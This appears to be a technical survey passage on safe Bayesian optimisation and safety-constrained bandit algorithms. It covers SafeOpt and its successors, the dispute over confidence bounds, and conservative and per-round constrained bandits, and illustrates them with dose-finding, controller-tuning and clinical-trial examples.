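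SafeOpt also stops measuring options that can no longer help. If the interval for a dose's effect runs from 0.2 to 0.5, that dose cannot be the best, since a dose of 0.5 is already known to have an effect of at least 0.6. If the dose also lies more than 0.25 inside the edge of the safe set, measuring it cannot expand the set either.

### The two guarantees

SafeOpt cannot promise to find the best option overall, so Sui and colleagues compare it with the best option that a safe learner could reach. Suppose the learner can learn f only to within an error of ε. From a safe set S, it can then certify every x for which some x′ in S satisfies

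f(x′) − ε − L d(x′, x) ≥ h.

Repeating this step from the seed until it adds nothing new gives the reachable region. Let f*_ε be the highest value of f in that region.

The theorem assumes that the slope limit is correct, that the squared norm of f is at most B, that every option in the seed is safe, and that the noise is bounded and averages zero given the past. The confidence interval extends √β_t standard deviations either side of the mean, where β_t is the value from GP-UCB's regret bound for functions of bounded norm and depends on the maximum information gain γ_t. Let x_t be the option measured in round t, and x̂_t the option with the highest lower bound in the safe set. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, both of the following hold:

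- f(x_t) ≥ h in every round t ≥ 1, and
- f(x̂_t) ≥ f*_ε − ε in every round t ≥ t*.

Here t* is the smallest whole number for which

t* / (β_t* γ_t*) ≥ C (|R| + 1) / ε², with C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/σ²),

where |R| is the number of options that a learner with perfect knowledge of f inside the safe set could reach.

If all the confidence intervals are correct, every option x′ the learner certifies is safe, because f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L d(x, x′) ≥ ℓ(x) − L d(x, x′) ≥ h. The proof of near-optimality starts with a period in which the safe set stays the same. During this period, the widest remaining interval shrinks as the learner measures. Once every possible expander's interval is narrower than ε, either the next measurement enlarges the safe set or the learner has already certified the whole region reachable with error ε. Each enlargement adds at least one option, so there are at most |R| enlargements.

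The second guarantee takes effect very late. With 100 reachable options, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and the noise variance of 0.1 from the dose example, t* would exceed 200 billion even if γ stayed at 1, which is less than the information from one measurement in that example. The first guarantee applies from the first measurement, but intervals this wide can prevent the safe set from growing at all.

### What stays out of reach

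Suppose a drug's effect is 1 at a dose of 0.5, falls to −0.2 at 1.2 and rises to 2 at 2.4. The best dose is 2.4, but a learner that starts from 0.5 can never certify that dose as safe. If the slope limit is correct, the learner cannot certify doses beyond a harmful one, because it would have to certify the harmful dose too. SafeOpt settles near 0.5 with half the possible effect, and its guarantee still holds because f*_ε is the highest value on the near side of the dip. To reach 2.4, the doctor would need a second safe seed on the far side.

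A dip can block the search even if none of the doses in it are harmful. If the available doses are 0.05 apart and the slope limit is 2, knowing one dose's effect exactly certifies the next dose as safe only when that effect is at least 0.1 above the threshold. A stretch of several doses with an effect of 0.05 is therefore safe, but the search cannot cross it. Setting the slope limit higher than necessary creates more of these barriers.

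*GoSafe* (2021) extends SafeOpt for robots and can cross some of these barriers. Because a robot's trial takes time, the learner can start one with an uncertain controller and switch to a safe backup if the robot's motion becomes dangerous. A doctor usually cannot do this after giving an injection.

Even within the reachable region, the learner has to use some measurements to expand the set of options it has certified as safe. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with Safe-UCB, which plays the certified option with the highest upper bound, on 100 random functions over a grid of 2,500 points, with 100 different seeds for each function. After 100 measurements, SafeOpt had lower regret than Safe-UCB. Safe-UCB sometimes ignored unpromising points just above the safety threshold, although measuring them would have allowed it to reach better ones. GP-UCB had negative regret relative to the reachable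 maximum because it found better points outside the region, but some of its measurements there were unsafe.

Two other tests used recorded data. In one, the options were films and the safety threshold was the average rating. For one user, the search started from *Return of the Jedi*. GP-UCB's fourth recommendation to that user fell below the threshold, while the first four from SafeOpt and Safe-UCB were all above it. The other test used data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, covering 126 electrode settings. In both tests, GP-UCB soon made unsafe choices, while SafeOpt and Safe-UCB did so very rarely.

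### StageOpt and GoOSE

SafeOpt uses one function for both reward and safety, but a treatment can work well and still be painful. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) introduces StageOpt, which models the reward and each safety measure separately, with a slope limit and threshold for every safety measure. StageOpt also separates expanding the safe set from optimizing within it, two tasks that SafeOpt mixes. It first expands the set until it has estimated the possible expanders to a chosen accuracy or has used a fixed number of rounds, then applies an upper-confidence-bound rule inside the set. This is simpler, but the first stage may use many measurements to certify regions where the reward is low.

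GoOSE, from *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), expands the safe set only where that could help certify an option proposed by an ordinary algorithm that ignores safety, such as GP-UCB. If GoOSE can already certify the proposed option as safe, the learner measures it. Otherwise, the learner measures safe options that could help certify it. If that fails, the algorithm proposes another option. In the dose example, a proposal of 0.9 would lead to measurements near 0.8, while SafeOpt might take as many near 0.2. The number of measurements this saves depends on the quality of the proposals.

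### Tuning a quadrotor

These methods have been used most to tune controllers, where each measurement is an experiment on a machine. In the general approach, which engineers call Bayesian optimisation, they model performance with a Gaussian process and use the model to choose the next setting to try.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, applied SafeOpt to a small drone with four rotors. They tuned two numbers, called gains, that determine how far the drone tilts in response to its position error and its speed. Each gain could take 100 values, which gave 10,000 combinations, some of which would certainly cause a crash. In each experiment, the drone had five seconds to move one metre. The seed was a stable controller that performed poorly, and they set the threshold slightly below its performance. Without that slack,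 the algorithm could not have certified any neighbouring combinations as safe.

After 30 experiments, the algorithm had found a controller with a fast, smooth response, and no experiment had fallen below the threshold. It first tried settings close to the seed, then moved outward in larger steps, and finally searched more finely around the best settings. Ordinary GP-UCB would have started with a pair of gains that makes the drone unstable.

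However, thirty experiments are weak evidence about rare failures. If each had an independent 5% chance of violating the threshold, a run of 30 would still have no violations 21% of the time. The safety theorem does not cover these experiments either, because Berkenkamp and colleagues changed the algorithm in two ways. They dropped the slope limit and certified a setting whenever its own lower bound was above the threshold, which Sui and colleagues had noted can work in practice. They also fixed the confidence interval at two standard deviations instead of using the theorem's formula. A follow-up, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), extended SafeOpt to several safety constraints and proved that the learner eventually explores the whole reachable region, again provided that the confidence intervals are correct.

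### The dispute over confidence bounds

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) argued in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that practical versions of SafeOpt had lost their safety guarantee. To their knowledge, every implementation replaced the theorem's confidence intervals with a shortcut, such as two, three or four standard deviations. The likely reason is that the theorem's intervals can extend hundreds of standard deviations from the mean, which makes them unusable.

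A fixed width of two is too narrow for many functions that satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Where the learner has no data, a typical model gives an interval from −2 to 2, but a function with a norm of 10 can take values as high as 10. Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with this norm and drew 10,000 sets of noisy data from each. On average, the true function fell outside the interval at some point in 27% of the data sets, and this share varied greatly between functions.

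They also showed that a valid interval need not be hundreds of standard deviations wide. From results in a 2012 doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori, they derived the width

‖f‖ + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ),

where ‖f‖ is the norm of the function, R measures the scale of the noise, λ is the noise variance in the model and K is the matrix of covariances between the measured points. The learner can calculate everything in this formula except ‖f‖, for which it needs an upper bound. The next table shows what happened when Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt with different widths, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with a norm of 10. For the calculated widths they set δ to 1%. Final performance is the value of the chosen option above the threshold, as a share of the highest value possible.

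| Width of the intervals | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Calculated with norm bound 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Calculated with norm bound 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Calculated with norm bound 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

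With the correct bound of 10, a million runs produced no violations, but almost a third of them never got beyond the seed. With a bound of 2.5, the average violation rate was just under 1%. The rate on the worst function was over 13%, however, and the guarantee has to hold for each function separately.

The experimenters knew the correct bound only because they had built the functions themselves. An engineer with a new machine does not know the norm of its performance function. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper limit. Several can produce estimates from a function's exact values, but these are generally only lower limits. The bound cannot be found by trial and error either, because a learner that must avoid every violation has to be safe from the first experiment. Doubling the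 bound as a precaution more than doubled the number of runs that never started.

The theorem of Sui and colleagues still holds under its assumptions. The criticism means that a user who picks a width of two, or guesses a norm bound, cannot cite the theorem as evidence that an experiment is safe. The successful experiments remain evidence for those particular machines and settings.

### Safety from a slope limit alone

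Fiedler and colleagues proposed to remove the Gaussian process from the safety calculation. Their algorithm, LoSBO, requires a slope limit L and a number E that the measurement error never exceeds. After a measurement y at option x, it certifies every x′ with

y − E − L d(x, x′) ≥ h.

If a dose has a measured effect of 0.7 and the error is at most 0.1, the true effect is at least 0.6. With a slope limit of 2, all doses within 0.3 of it are safe, as in the SafeOpt example. These doses are certain to be safe if the slope limit L and the error bound E are correct. The Gaussian process only helps choose which safe option to measure next, so the user can adjust its intervals without affecting safety.

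In the same simulations, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in only 0.02% of runs, and reached a final performance of 90.9%. It did better than SafeOpt with the correct norm bound because it could explore with intervals of two standard deviations.

Those simulations were favourable to LoSBO in some respects. The experimenters calculated the slope limit from the true function and added 10%, and the measurement errors were at most 0.01. With larger errors, LoSBO can certify far fewer options. If E were 0.7 in the dose example, a measured effect of 0.7 would certify nothing new. LoSBO certifies options from single measurements, so it does not average repeated ones to narrow its uncertainty, as a Gaussian process can. Every run also started on the same safe stretch as the function's highest point, so the results do not show how any of the methods would handle two separate peaks. No theorem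 shows that LoSBO finds the best reachable option, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it could fail to explore properly in unusual cases, although they did not observe any.

In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue for slope limits and bounded errors to control engineers, who already use both in other methods. They suggest deriving the slope limit from physics or a detailed simulation, and leave the user to judge whether the limit is sound. A wrong limit can still cause an accident, but an engineer can interpret the limit as the most that performance can change when a setting changes by one unit.

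Both SafeOpt and LoSBO also check a finite grid of options, which becomes impractical as the number of settings grows. With 100 values per setting, two settings give 10,000 combinations and six give a trillion. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB avoids the grid by using each measurement to certify a ball of settings around it as safe, then searching each ball for the highest upper confidence bound. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* avoids both the grid and the slope limit by choosing the most informative safe settings directly from the Gaussian process, so its safety again depends on that model.

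### Bounds from random samples

Two later papers construct the confidence bounds by simulation. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) deals with measurement noise. The usual theorems assume that extreme noise is no more common than under a normal distribution, which can fail for radar readings and network delays. The new method only requires that the noise can be sampled at random. In each round it draws many samples by computer simulation, which puts no wear on the machine, and takes the largest as a bound on the actual error. For one measured quantity, with a 1% chance of exceeding the bound and 99% confidence in that figure, it needs 508 samples in the first round and 1,104 in the twentieth.

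This makes SafeOpt usable with more kinds of noise, but it does not resolve the main objection of Fiedler and colleagues, because the method still assumes that the norm is known. It also uses the norm to limit the function's slope, so a value that is too low makes the confidence intervals too narrow and the steps beyond them too large. Tokmak and colleagues tested the method on synthetic problems and on a simulated robot arm.

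*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, April 2026) removed the need for a norm bound or a slope limit. The user specifies a way to generate random functions that might describe the machine. After each experiment, the algorithm generates many such functions, adjusts them to fit the data, and takes the lowest and highest values at each setting as its bounds. If the true function is like one more draw from the same source, it will probably lie between these bounds. The generated functions may include sudden jumps, which a slope limit would exclude.

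The number of functions required grows with the number of settings. With 100 settings, one function to learn, a 5% chance of error and 99% confidence, the basic theorem requires about 4,700 functions. For the quadrotor's 10,000 settings, it would require about 400,000. A refined version of the theorem can give tighter bounds.

The guarantee now depends on the user's choice of random functions. SafeOpt's theorem covers every function that meets its assumptions, while the new theorem covers a function drawn at random from the user's model. If that model generates only smooth functions and the real machine becomes unstable abruptly, the stated probability does not apply. Tokmak and colleagues state explicitly that this is a modelling assumption. They tuned a real Furuta pendulum, which hangs from a motor-driven rotating arm, and had no safety violations in 20 rounds. Like the 30 quadrotor experiments,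 this result shows that the method can work on a real machine but provides little evidence about rare failures.

### The assessment in 2026

Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, reviewed 110 studies in which Bayesian optimisation tuned a controller on real hardware. Sixteen used safe exploration, on machines including quadrotors, pendulums and legged robots, and 57 used the basic method without extensions. The reviewers conclude that the available methods are much more advanced than those engineers use outside laboratory demonstrations.

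The review largely agrees with Fiedler and colleagues on the confidence bounds, which is unsurprising since Menn and Trimpe worked on both papers. Another reviewer, Schoellig, worked on the quadrotor experiments. The reviewers find that most applications still use a constant, such as two or three standard deviations, which they say often invalidates the guarantee but may still produce usefully cautious behaviour. They also say that safety depends heavily on the settings of the Gaussian process, such as how quickly it allows performance to change. One study of an autonomous racing car reported violations caused by wrong settings. Many studies therefore fix the settings in advance, though it is not always clear how to choose them for a machine whose behaviour is unknown.

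The reviewers do not consider LoSBO a complete solution either, because finding a valid slope limit is also hard. They suggest estimating it from a simulation or from a study of the machine's sensitivity to each setting. Engineers have already used a Lipschitz-based method of this kind to tune a car's steering controller.

The review also covers methods for cases where failure is tolerable. Some allow a limited number of violations, and others learn to avoid settings that have caused crashes. These methods may be the better choice if a crash only spoils a test run. Fiedler and colleagues point out that accepting a few crashes permits bolder exploration and can lead to a better controller.

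## Keeping to a baseline and to unknown limits, 2016 to 2026

SafeOpt's guarantees cover the safety of each measurement and the quality of the option found at the end, but they do not limit the reward lost along the way. That loss matters to a hospital or company that has to serve people while it learns. Bandit researchers have studied regret under several safety requirements. Some require the learner's total reward never to fall far below what an existing policy, the baseline, would have earned. Others require every choice to respect a limit, although the learner does not initially know which choices do. A more lenient version lets the learner break the limit as long as the violations are few or small.

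### Saving up for experiments

Suppose a hospital's standard treatment cures half of its patients. The hospital wants to try new treatments, but at no point may it have lost more than 10% of the cures that the standard treatment would have produced. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, studied this problem. If the baseline has mean reward μ₀ and the permitted loss is a fraction α, the mean rewards of the arms played must satisfy

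μ(arm 1) + … + μ(arm t) ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t for every round t,

where "arm s" is the arm played in round s. The left side minus the right side is the budget, which must never become negative.

In the example, the requirement is 0.45 cures per patient. The standard treatment produces 0.5, so each patient who receives it adds 0.05 to the surplus. A new treatment might cure nobody, so trying it on one patient could use up 0.45 of the surplus. The surplus from nine patients on the standard treatment is therefore enough to try a new treatment once.

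Wu and colleagues' rule, Conservative UCB, first finds the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, as UCB1 does. It then uses lower confidence bounds for all the new arms to calculate the lowest value the budget could plausibly have if the learner played that arm. The learner plays the arm if this value is at least zero, and otherwise plays the baseline.

The learner recalculates the loss from past trials as it gathers data. Suppose 100 patients have received a new treatment, and its lower confidence bound has risen from 0 to 0.4. Each of those patients now counts as a loss of 0.05 instead of 0.45, which returns 40 to the budget and allows 88 more trials of an unknown treatment. Once the lower bound passes 0.45, trials of the new treatment add to the budget.

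A simpler rule, BudgetFirst, plays the baseline until the budget covers the worst-case regret of an ordinary UCB rule, then runs that rule without further checks. For two arms and 10,000 patients, UCB1's worst-case regret bound is 858. At 0.05 per patient, building up that budget takes 17,160 patients, more than the whole trial. Even with a million patients, the first 210,000 would have to get the standard treatment.

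### What the constraint costs

With probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB satisfies the constraint in every round and has a regret of order

√(KTL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where K is the number of new arms and L is a confidence term of order ln(KT/δ). The first part is the usual regret of a UCB rule. The second is the cost of caution, which grows only logarithmically with the horizon. BudgetFirst instead multiplies the first part by 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example.

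A more detailed bound shows when caution is expensive. Apart from a small constant term, the extra regret is at most

(6L / (αμ₀)) × Σ Δ₀ / max{Δ_i, Δ₀ − Δ_i},

where Δ₀ is the baseline's gap, Δ_i is the gap of new arm i, and the sum runs over the new arms. If the baseline is nearly the best arm and most of the new arms are clearly worse, most of the fractions are small: the learner soon drops the bad arms, and the rounds spent on the baseline lose little. The best arm's own fraction is 1, and no fraction exceeds 2.

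The constants are large, however. Wu and colleagues simulated a baseline with mean 0.5, one better arm with mean 0.6 and three worse arms with mean 0.4. For 10,000 rounds and a permitted loss of 10%, the formula allows an extra regret of about 5,400, even with the tighter of their two confidence terms. Always playing the baseline would give a regret of only 1,000. In the simulations, the rule eventually performed nearly as well as ordinary UCB, and estimating the baseline's mean from data made it only slightly worse.

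They also proved that some extra cost is unavoidable. Under mild conditions, any rule that satisfies the constraint on every problem must, on some problem, have a regret of at least

max{ K / (51.5 αμ₀), √(KT) / 7.2 }.

With four new arms, a baseline mean of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the first term is larger only if the permitted loss is below about 0.6%. For looser constraints, the lower bound is the ordinary regret from learning. The proof requires the constraint to hold only in the last round, so enforcing it throughout changes the worst-case rate by at most a logarithm. Early enforcement can still matter in practice, because a rule that has to satisfy the constraint only at the end can explore heavily at the start. In the simulations, such a rule had low regret but violated the constraint in early rounds.

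When an adversary chooses the rewards of the new arms, the extra term in Wu and colleagues' bound rises to order KL²/(αμ₀)². In 2016 they did not know whether the adversarial problem is inherently harder or whether a better algorithm or proof would reduce this term.

This constraint concerns mean rewards, so an unlucky run of patients can push the actual number of cures below the limit. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the constraint to the rewards received, for uses such as health care and investment where the total must stay above the limit with certainty. This requires a baseline with a known, constant reward. If rewards cannot be negative, the learner can meet the constraint by trying a new arm only when its total reward would stay above the limit even if that arm gave zero.

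### When the best choice varies

A company's existing policy may show different products to different customers. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extended the budget test to this case under a linear model of rewards. The company has used its policy for a long time, so the learner can usually treat the policy's expected rewards as known.

Outside linear models, it is hard to construct a valid confidence bound for each option. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025), in *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, avoid needing such bounds by using any prediction method whose total squared error stays close to that of the best model in its class. They work with costs instead of rewards and require the learner's total expected cost to be at most (1 + α) times the baseline's. In each round, the learner predicts the cost of each of the K options and draws one at random. An option whose prediction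 exceeds the lowest by g has probability 1/(K + γg), where γ controls the amount of exploration, and the option with the lowest prediction gets the remaining probability. With predictions of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 and γ = 20, the probabilities are 71%, 20% and 9%.

The learner plays the drawn option only if it passes a budget test. The test adds up the predicted costs of the exploratory rounds, the known costs of the baseline rounds and a safety margin of

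16 √( m (E + ln(4/δ)) ),

where m is the number of exploratory rounds so far and E bounds the prediction method's excess error. This one margin replaces separate confidence bounds for all the options. With neural networks, for which E grows like ln T, the regret is of order √(KT ln T) + K ln T/α. A second algorithm replaces T in the first term with the total cost of the best policy, apart from logarithms, which helps when that cost is low.

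The margin is very cautious at the start. In the theorem, E is at least 1, so with δ = 0.05 the margin is at least 37 after one exploratory round. If the baseline has a loss of 0.5 per round and the permitted excess is 10%, the learner needs about 740 baseline rounds before it can explore again. Deb and colleagues nevertheless report that on real data their algorithms kept to the constraint and did much better than earlier conservative methods.

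### Why a fixed allowance is not enough

A permitted loss of 10% grows with the trial, reaching 500 cures after 10,000 patients. A hospital might prefer to promise that it will fall no more than a handful of cures behind its standard treatment, however long the trial lasts. Lattimore (2015) proved in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* that keeping this promise can mean losing a large number of cures when another treatment is better. If a rule's worst-case regret against one of K arms is at most B, its worst-case regret over T rounds against some other arm is at least of order KT/B.

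A learner that must stay close to a baseline may be unable to run enough trials to identify a better option. Suppose a hospital may lose at most 10 cures relative to the baseline. If a new treatment's cure rate is lower by 0.05, the hospital can give it to only 200 patients. But it takes about 400 patients to tell a treatment that is worse by 0.05 from one that is better by the same amount. The hospital may therefore never adopt a treatment that is better by a little under 0.1, and so lose close to 1,000 cures over 10,000 patients. If the hospital may lose only one cure, the possible loss is of the same order as the number of patients.

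Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, cite this result as their reason for leaving bandit problems aside. When the learner sees only the reward of the arm it plays, constant regret against a fixed baseline arm forces linear worst-case regret against other arms. Their algorithm, COMPASS-Hedge, requires the outcome of every option after each round, which an investor can get from share prices. It keeps regret against the baseline to order ln² T and stays within logarithmic factors of the best rates, both for fixed distributions and for rewards chosen by an adversary that reacts only moderately to the learner. They also point out that the conservative constraint alone permits a loss proportional to T, although Wu and colleagues' rule also has sublinear regret.

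Baselines that already experiment are an exception. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) considers a baseline that picks each arm with probability at least q. The learner can then keep its regret to at most 1 against the baseline and to order √T/q against any arm, ignoring logarithmic factors. For example, a hospital whose standard policy already gives a new treatment to 5% of patients learns about it without departing from the baseline. With 10,000 patients, however, √T/q is 2,000, 20 times the usual √T.

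### A limit in every round

A constraint on totals lets the learner offset harm to some people with benefits to others. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, give an example with two treatments. The first has a reward of 0.5 and never harms anyone, while the second has a reward of 1 and always causes harm. If harm is allowed in up to 10% of rounds overall, the best policy gives the second treatment to 1,000 of 10,000 patients. If each patient's expected harm must instead stay below 10%, no patient should get the second treatment.

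Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, studied limits of this kind in linear bandits. Their learner observes a loss that depends on an unknown vector. The same vector determines which options are safe through a relationship the learner knows, but the learner never measures safety directly. Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, has two phases.

- In the first phase, the learner picks options at random from a small set that is safe for every possible value of the unknown vector. This set exists because the learner has an upper bound on the vector's length.
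- In the second phase, it builds a confidence ellipsoid for the vector, keeps only the options that are safe for every vector in the ellipsoid, and plays the one with the lowest plausible loss.

The learner is thus pessimistic about safety and optimistic about the loss. Suppose a single drug's side effects are proportional to the dose, are known to be at most 1 per unit, and must not exceed 0.3. Doses up to 0.3 are safe from the start. If later data show that the side effects per unit are between 0.4 and 0.6, the learner can use doses up to 0.5. If the true figure is 0.5, doses up to 0.6 are safe, but the learner cannot yet use those above 0.5.

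The regret depends on the slack at the best safe option, which is how far its side effects are below the limit. If there is some slack and the learner knows how much, a first phase of moderate length is enough to certify the best option as safe, and the total regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. If the best option lies exactly on the limit, the learner can approach it but never certify it. After a first phase of N rounds, the edge of the certified set is about 1/√N from the true limit, so the total regret is about N + T/√N. Choosing N of order T^(2/3) minimizes this sum and gives regret of the same order, as in explore-then-commit. The slower rate applies to many natural problems. For example, when a drug's benefits and side effects both rise with the dose, the best safe dose is at the limit.

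Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, achieved a regret of order √T ln T for a related problem, in which the expected reward itself must stay above a threshold in every round. The learner knows a baseline arm whose expected reward is above the threshold, and it explores by mixing this arm with others. If the baseline cures half of patients and the threshold is 0.45, a mixture of 90% baseline and 10% new treatment is safe even if the new treatment cures no one. As the learner gathers data, it can confirm that mixtures with less of the baseline are safe. It plays the arm that currently looks best only if that arm's lower confidence bound is above the threshold.

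A learner that keeps to a threshold of 90% of the baseline's reward in every round also satisfies the conservative constraint with a permitted loss of 10%, but the stricter requirement slows learning. In the hospital example, one patient in ten can receive the full new treatment under the conservative rule, while every patient receives a tenth of it under the per-round rule. The effect of a tenth of the treatment is ten times smaller, so measuring it equally well takes a hundred times as many observations. Because the per-round rule provides an observation from every patient instead of one in ten, it needs about ten times as many patients overall.

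### Slack in the known option

The distance between the known safe option and the limit also determines how fast the learner can explore. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, give each option a reward and a separate cost, both of which the learner observes. The expected cost must stay below a limit τ in every round. The learner knows one safe option with reward r₀ and cost c₀, and its regret is of order

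(1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) d√T,

apart from logarithms, where d is the number of features. The denominator is the slack. The numerator bounds what the learner loses in each round it spends on the safe option. Suppose the safe treatment has a reward of 0.5 and the limit on side effects is 20%. If 10% of patients on the safe treatment suffer side effects, the factor before d√T is 6. If 19% do, it is 51, because the learner can mix in only tiny amounts of anything new. With no slack at all, the bound is infinite.

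This rate does not carry over directly to the problem that Amani and colleagues studied, where the learner has to infer safety from the losses. The method also needs options that can be mixed, which excludes choices such as whether to operate on a patient. For separate arms, Pacchiano and colleagues require the constraint to hold only on average over a random choice. The learner could then give an unsafe treatment to a randomly chosen tenth of patients and a harmless one to the rest. Chen and colleagues object that the number of patients who receive the unsafe treatment would still grow in proportion to T. Each patient's risk is within the limit before the draw, so whether this is acceptable depends on whether the limit should apply before or after the draw.

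### Expected harm and actual harm

Even a treatment whose expected side effects are below the limit can harm individual patients much more. In August 2026, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, proposed limiting each patient's actual side effects. Their learner sees a patient's characteristics and chooses a dose between 0 and 1. The dose scales both the average effects and their variability, so higher doses are less predictable. The side effects must stay below the limit τ with probability at least 1 − δ, which holds if

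g(dose) × ( c + κ √(2 ln(1/δ)) ) ≤ τ,

where c is the patient's expected side effects at full dose, κ measures the variability and g is a known dose-response curve.

Suppose c and τ are both 0.3, κ is 0.2 and g(dose) is simply the dose. A limit on expected side effects permits the full dose, although about half of the patients given it would exceed the limit if the variation is symmetric. Keeping each patient's risk of exceeding the limit to 5% means reducing the dose to 0.38, but over 10,000 patients that risk still allows 500 violations. Keeping the total risk of even one violation to at most 1% means lowering the dose to 0.22.

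The learner does not know c, so it checks safety using the highest plausible value. It uses an optimistic estimate of the treatment's benefit. It needs no safe treatment to start from, because a dose of zero is always safe and the known bounds on c and κ guarantee that some small doses are safe too. Its regret relative to the best dose that meets the stricter limit is of order d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. In experiments, the rule had substantially fewer violations than methods that limit expected side effects. These advantages depend on knowing the shape of the dose-response curve, which Dragazis and Pacchiano suggest estimating from earlier studies.

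### Optimism about safety

Pessimistic rules need a starting point known to be safe. Chen and colleagues remove this requirement with a rule that is optimistic about both safety and reward. Each arm has an unknown mean reward and an unknown mean risk. The learner keeps every arm whose lower confidence bound on risk is below the limit, and plays the one with the highest upper confidence bound on reward. Regret in each round is the larger of the amount by which the arm's reward falls below that of the best safe arm and the amount by which its risk exceeds the limit, so an unsafe arm's high reward cannot offset its risk.

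The analysis follows KL-UCB. An arm can be ruled out because its reward is too low or because its risk is too high, and the easier of the two comparisons determines how often the learner plays it. Suppose treatment A cures 90% of patients and is safe, and the limit on serious side effects is 10%. A new treatment cures 95% but causes serious side effects in 30%. Since KL(0.3, 0.1) is 0.154, the leading term of the bound is about 60 of 10,000 patients given the new treatment, of whom 18 would suffer serious side effects. With a million patients, the number given it rises to only 90. If the new treatment cured just 80%, the leading term based on cure rate alone would be 207 patients out of 10,000, but the high risk would still limit it to 60.

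Both the regret and the number of unsafe plays are of order ln T, and a lower bound shows that this regret rate is the best possible for long horizons. The worst-case regret is at most of order √(KT ln T). However, a treatment that is only slightly too risky takes a long time to rule out. If the new treatment harmed 12% of patients, about 4,400 of the 10,000 would receive it by the same formula, and about 88 more would be harmed than the limit permits.

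These rules treat an untested option as safe until the data show otherwise, so some of the first people to try it may suffer for the benefit of later ones. This may be reasonable if the harm is nausea, but not if it is heart failure. The calculation also holds only if the loss in a single round never exceeds 1.

### When the safe set has an unknown edge

With a finite number of arms, the learner can eventually tell which ones are unsafe, but when options vary continuously, it must also locate the boundary of the safe set. *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (2022), by Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, studies linear rewards with several unknown linear constraints. The safe set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners, and the best option is one of its corners.

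For every method there is provably a problem on which either the lost reward or the total violation over T rounds is at least of order √T, even when every corner except the best is clearly worse or clearly unsafe. A learner who knew the constraints would have only logarithmic regret on such a problem. After t rounds, the learner can locate the best corner only to within about 1/√t. If it is too cautious, it loses about that much reward, and if it is not cautious enough, it exceeds the limit by about that much. Over 10,000 rounds these errors add up to about 200, ignoring constants.

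The optimistic algorithm exceeds the limit by design. Under mild conditions, its regret is only of order ln² T, while its total violation is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Pessimistic methods avoid violations but have regret of order √T. Most of the optimistic algorithm's violations are small, and their total is also of order ln² T if it counts only the part of each violation above a fixed tolerance. For example, errors of 1/√t fall below a tolerance of 0.05 after 400 rounds.

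Chen and colleagues defend this approach by noting that engineers build in margins of safety, and that a patient whose liver score drops slightly more than the limit is hardly worse off. A doctor could also lower the stated limit by 0.05, which would keep most doses below the true limit. But every patient would then lose some benefit, and the total loss would again grow in proportion to T.

A similar rule can enforce a baseline in every round instead of in total. Das, Radji and colleagues (2026), in *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation*, consider trials on many farms, where one bad fertiliser can ruin a farmer even if the average yield rises. Each farm's expected result should be at least a fixed fraction of the baseline's. The learner chooses from a finite set of arms, and because the baseline is a mixture of these arms, at least one must meet the requirement. The regret is of order d²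 ln² T divided by the smallest relevant gap and multiplied by a factor for uneven noise. The expected number of violations is of order d, ignoring logarithmic factors. These results assume that changing conditions such as weather affect the variability of outcomes but not their averages.

### Finding the best safe option

A drug trial may aim to identify the best drug without giving any participant an unsafe dose. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) assumes that each drug's benefit and side effects are proportional to its dose. Drug i has benefit θ_i and side effects s_i per unit, and side effects may not exceed a limit γ. If no other limit on the dose applies, the highest safe dose is γ/s_i, and the best drug is the one with the greatest benefit at that dose, γθ_i/s_i. This may not be the drug with the greatest benefit per unit. With a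 limit of 1, a drug with benefit 2 and side effects 1 per unit achieves a benefit of 2, while a drug with benefit 3 and side effects 2 per unit achieves only 1.5.

The doctor knows a low safe dose for each drug and increases it step by step. Suppose a dose of 0.1 is known to be safe, the limit on side effects is 1, and the true side effects are 1 per unit of dose. If the doctor measures side effects of 0.1 at that dose, with a margin of error of 0.1, the figure per unit lies between 0 and 2, so a dose of 0.5 is safe. An equally precise and correct measurement at 0.5 narrows the range to between 0.8 and 1.2, so a dose of 0.83 is safe. The doctor also learns more about the benefit from higher doses, and drops a drug once its highest plausible benefit at a safe dose is below what another drug is sure to achieve.

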